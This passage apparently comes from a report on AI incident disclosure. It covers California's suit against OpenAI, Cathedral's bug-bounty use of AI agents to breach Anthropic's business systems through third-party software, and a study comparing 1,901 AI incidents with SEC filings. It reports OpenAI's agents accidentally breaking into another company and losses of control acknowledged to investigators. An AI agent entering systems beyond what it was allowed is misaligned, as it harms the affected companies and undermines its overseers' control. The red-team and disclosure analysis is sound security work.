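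The list does not include a failure to warn integrators or deployers. The claim about misleading statements comes closest, since a company that chose OpenAI's models because of its safety promises could say it was among those misled. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit mentions users of OpenAI's services as well as the public. But a win for the state would not by itself give the retailer a right to be told about the next incident.

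The fines would be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them could matter much more.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

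In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral deliberately used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company by accident. The argument afterwards was about what each side had to disclose. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic develops models, but here it was in the hospital's position, as a customer that depended on other companies' products.

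Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report of a Washington Post story. It says the agents saw meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models.

The two companies agree that Cathedral got in, but disagree about most of the rest:

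| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | A wake-up call: ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good research practice requires | It did not fully follow the rules of the programme |
| Disclosure | It reported its findings to Anthropic and wrote a report, which the Post saw in draft | It did not give a full account of what it had done inside the systems |

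Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It told federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. The exposed data included some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model code or weights.

Anthropic's complaint about disclosure is fair in principle. A company can't tell its customers whether their data are safe unless it knows everything an intruder touched, which Hugging Face had to reconstruct from its logs. Cathedral's wish to publish is also reasonable, because many companies use the same kind of software and could learn from the case. Cathedral has a commercial interest too, since it sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company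 Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was real. He said that outside software is a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

A supplier's other customers have the most to gain from disclosure but take no part in the argument over it. Anthropic can let outsiders test its own systems, but it can't authorize tests of software it rents from another company or decide when that company's customers hear about a flaw. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication doesn't help, because it protects people who evaluate a model, not people who test the sales department's software. A contract could require the supplier to tell all its customers about a serious flaw within a fixed number of days after finding a fix.

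### What 1,901 incidents show about disclosure

Individual cases can't show how often companies warn people about such failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared a large number of AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. In regular filings, companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

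The study started with 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dated between January 2016 and September 2026. For each one, a language model recorded the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose, and which organisations had provided or deployed the system. A second model and a person each checked a sample. For 1,901 of the incidents, the researchers could compare filings from both before and after the incident.

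The researchers used the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. Their codebook has no separate label for an upstream supplier, such as the developer whose model runs inside another firm's hiring tool, so the data can't show how often a fault began with one. Deployers may be harder to identify than providers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the two models scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers over three runs, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. These numbers measure consistency, though, not how often an incident record names either party.

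| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Neither | 50.0% |

Companies changed their filings to refer to the incident in only 1% of cases, and they reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Filings had mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but neither the filing before the changes nor the one after mentioned that type of risk.

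Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks to companies, not the harm to other people. This follows fairly directly from what the law requires. A company discloses a missed melanoma if the hospital's patients are likely to sue, but usually leaves out small harms to millions of people. They suggest requiring companies to disclose their effects on others as well, or having public authorities hold companies accountable for those effects so that they become financial risks that investors care about.

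The result depends on how closely an incident must match a filing. The study sorted both into 24 types of risk and found that 50% of incidents never appeared in a filing. That share falls to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% if any mention of any AI harm counts. But almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, so a stricter test would make the companies look worse. Even a good match would be of little use to the retailer, who couldn't tell from "our AI may contain security vulnerabilities" which product was affected or what to do.

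The sample is also limited to companies that file with the SEC, which leaves out most hospitals, small integrators and private developers. About two-thirds of the original 9,001 incidents came from a database that groups news reports, so the study over-represents incidents that journalists notice. A company may have warned its customers privately without telling investors. No database can count failures that nobody made public, such as the 50 or more losses of control that, according to California, OpenAI had acknowledged only to investigators.
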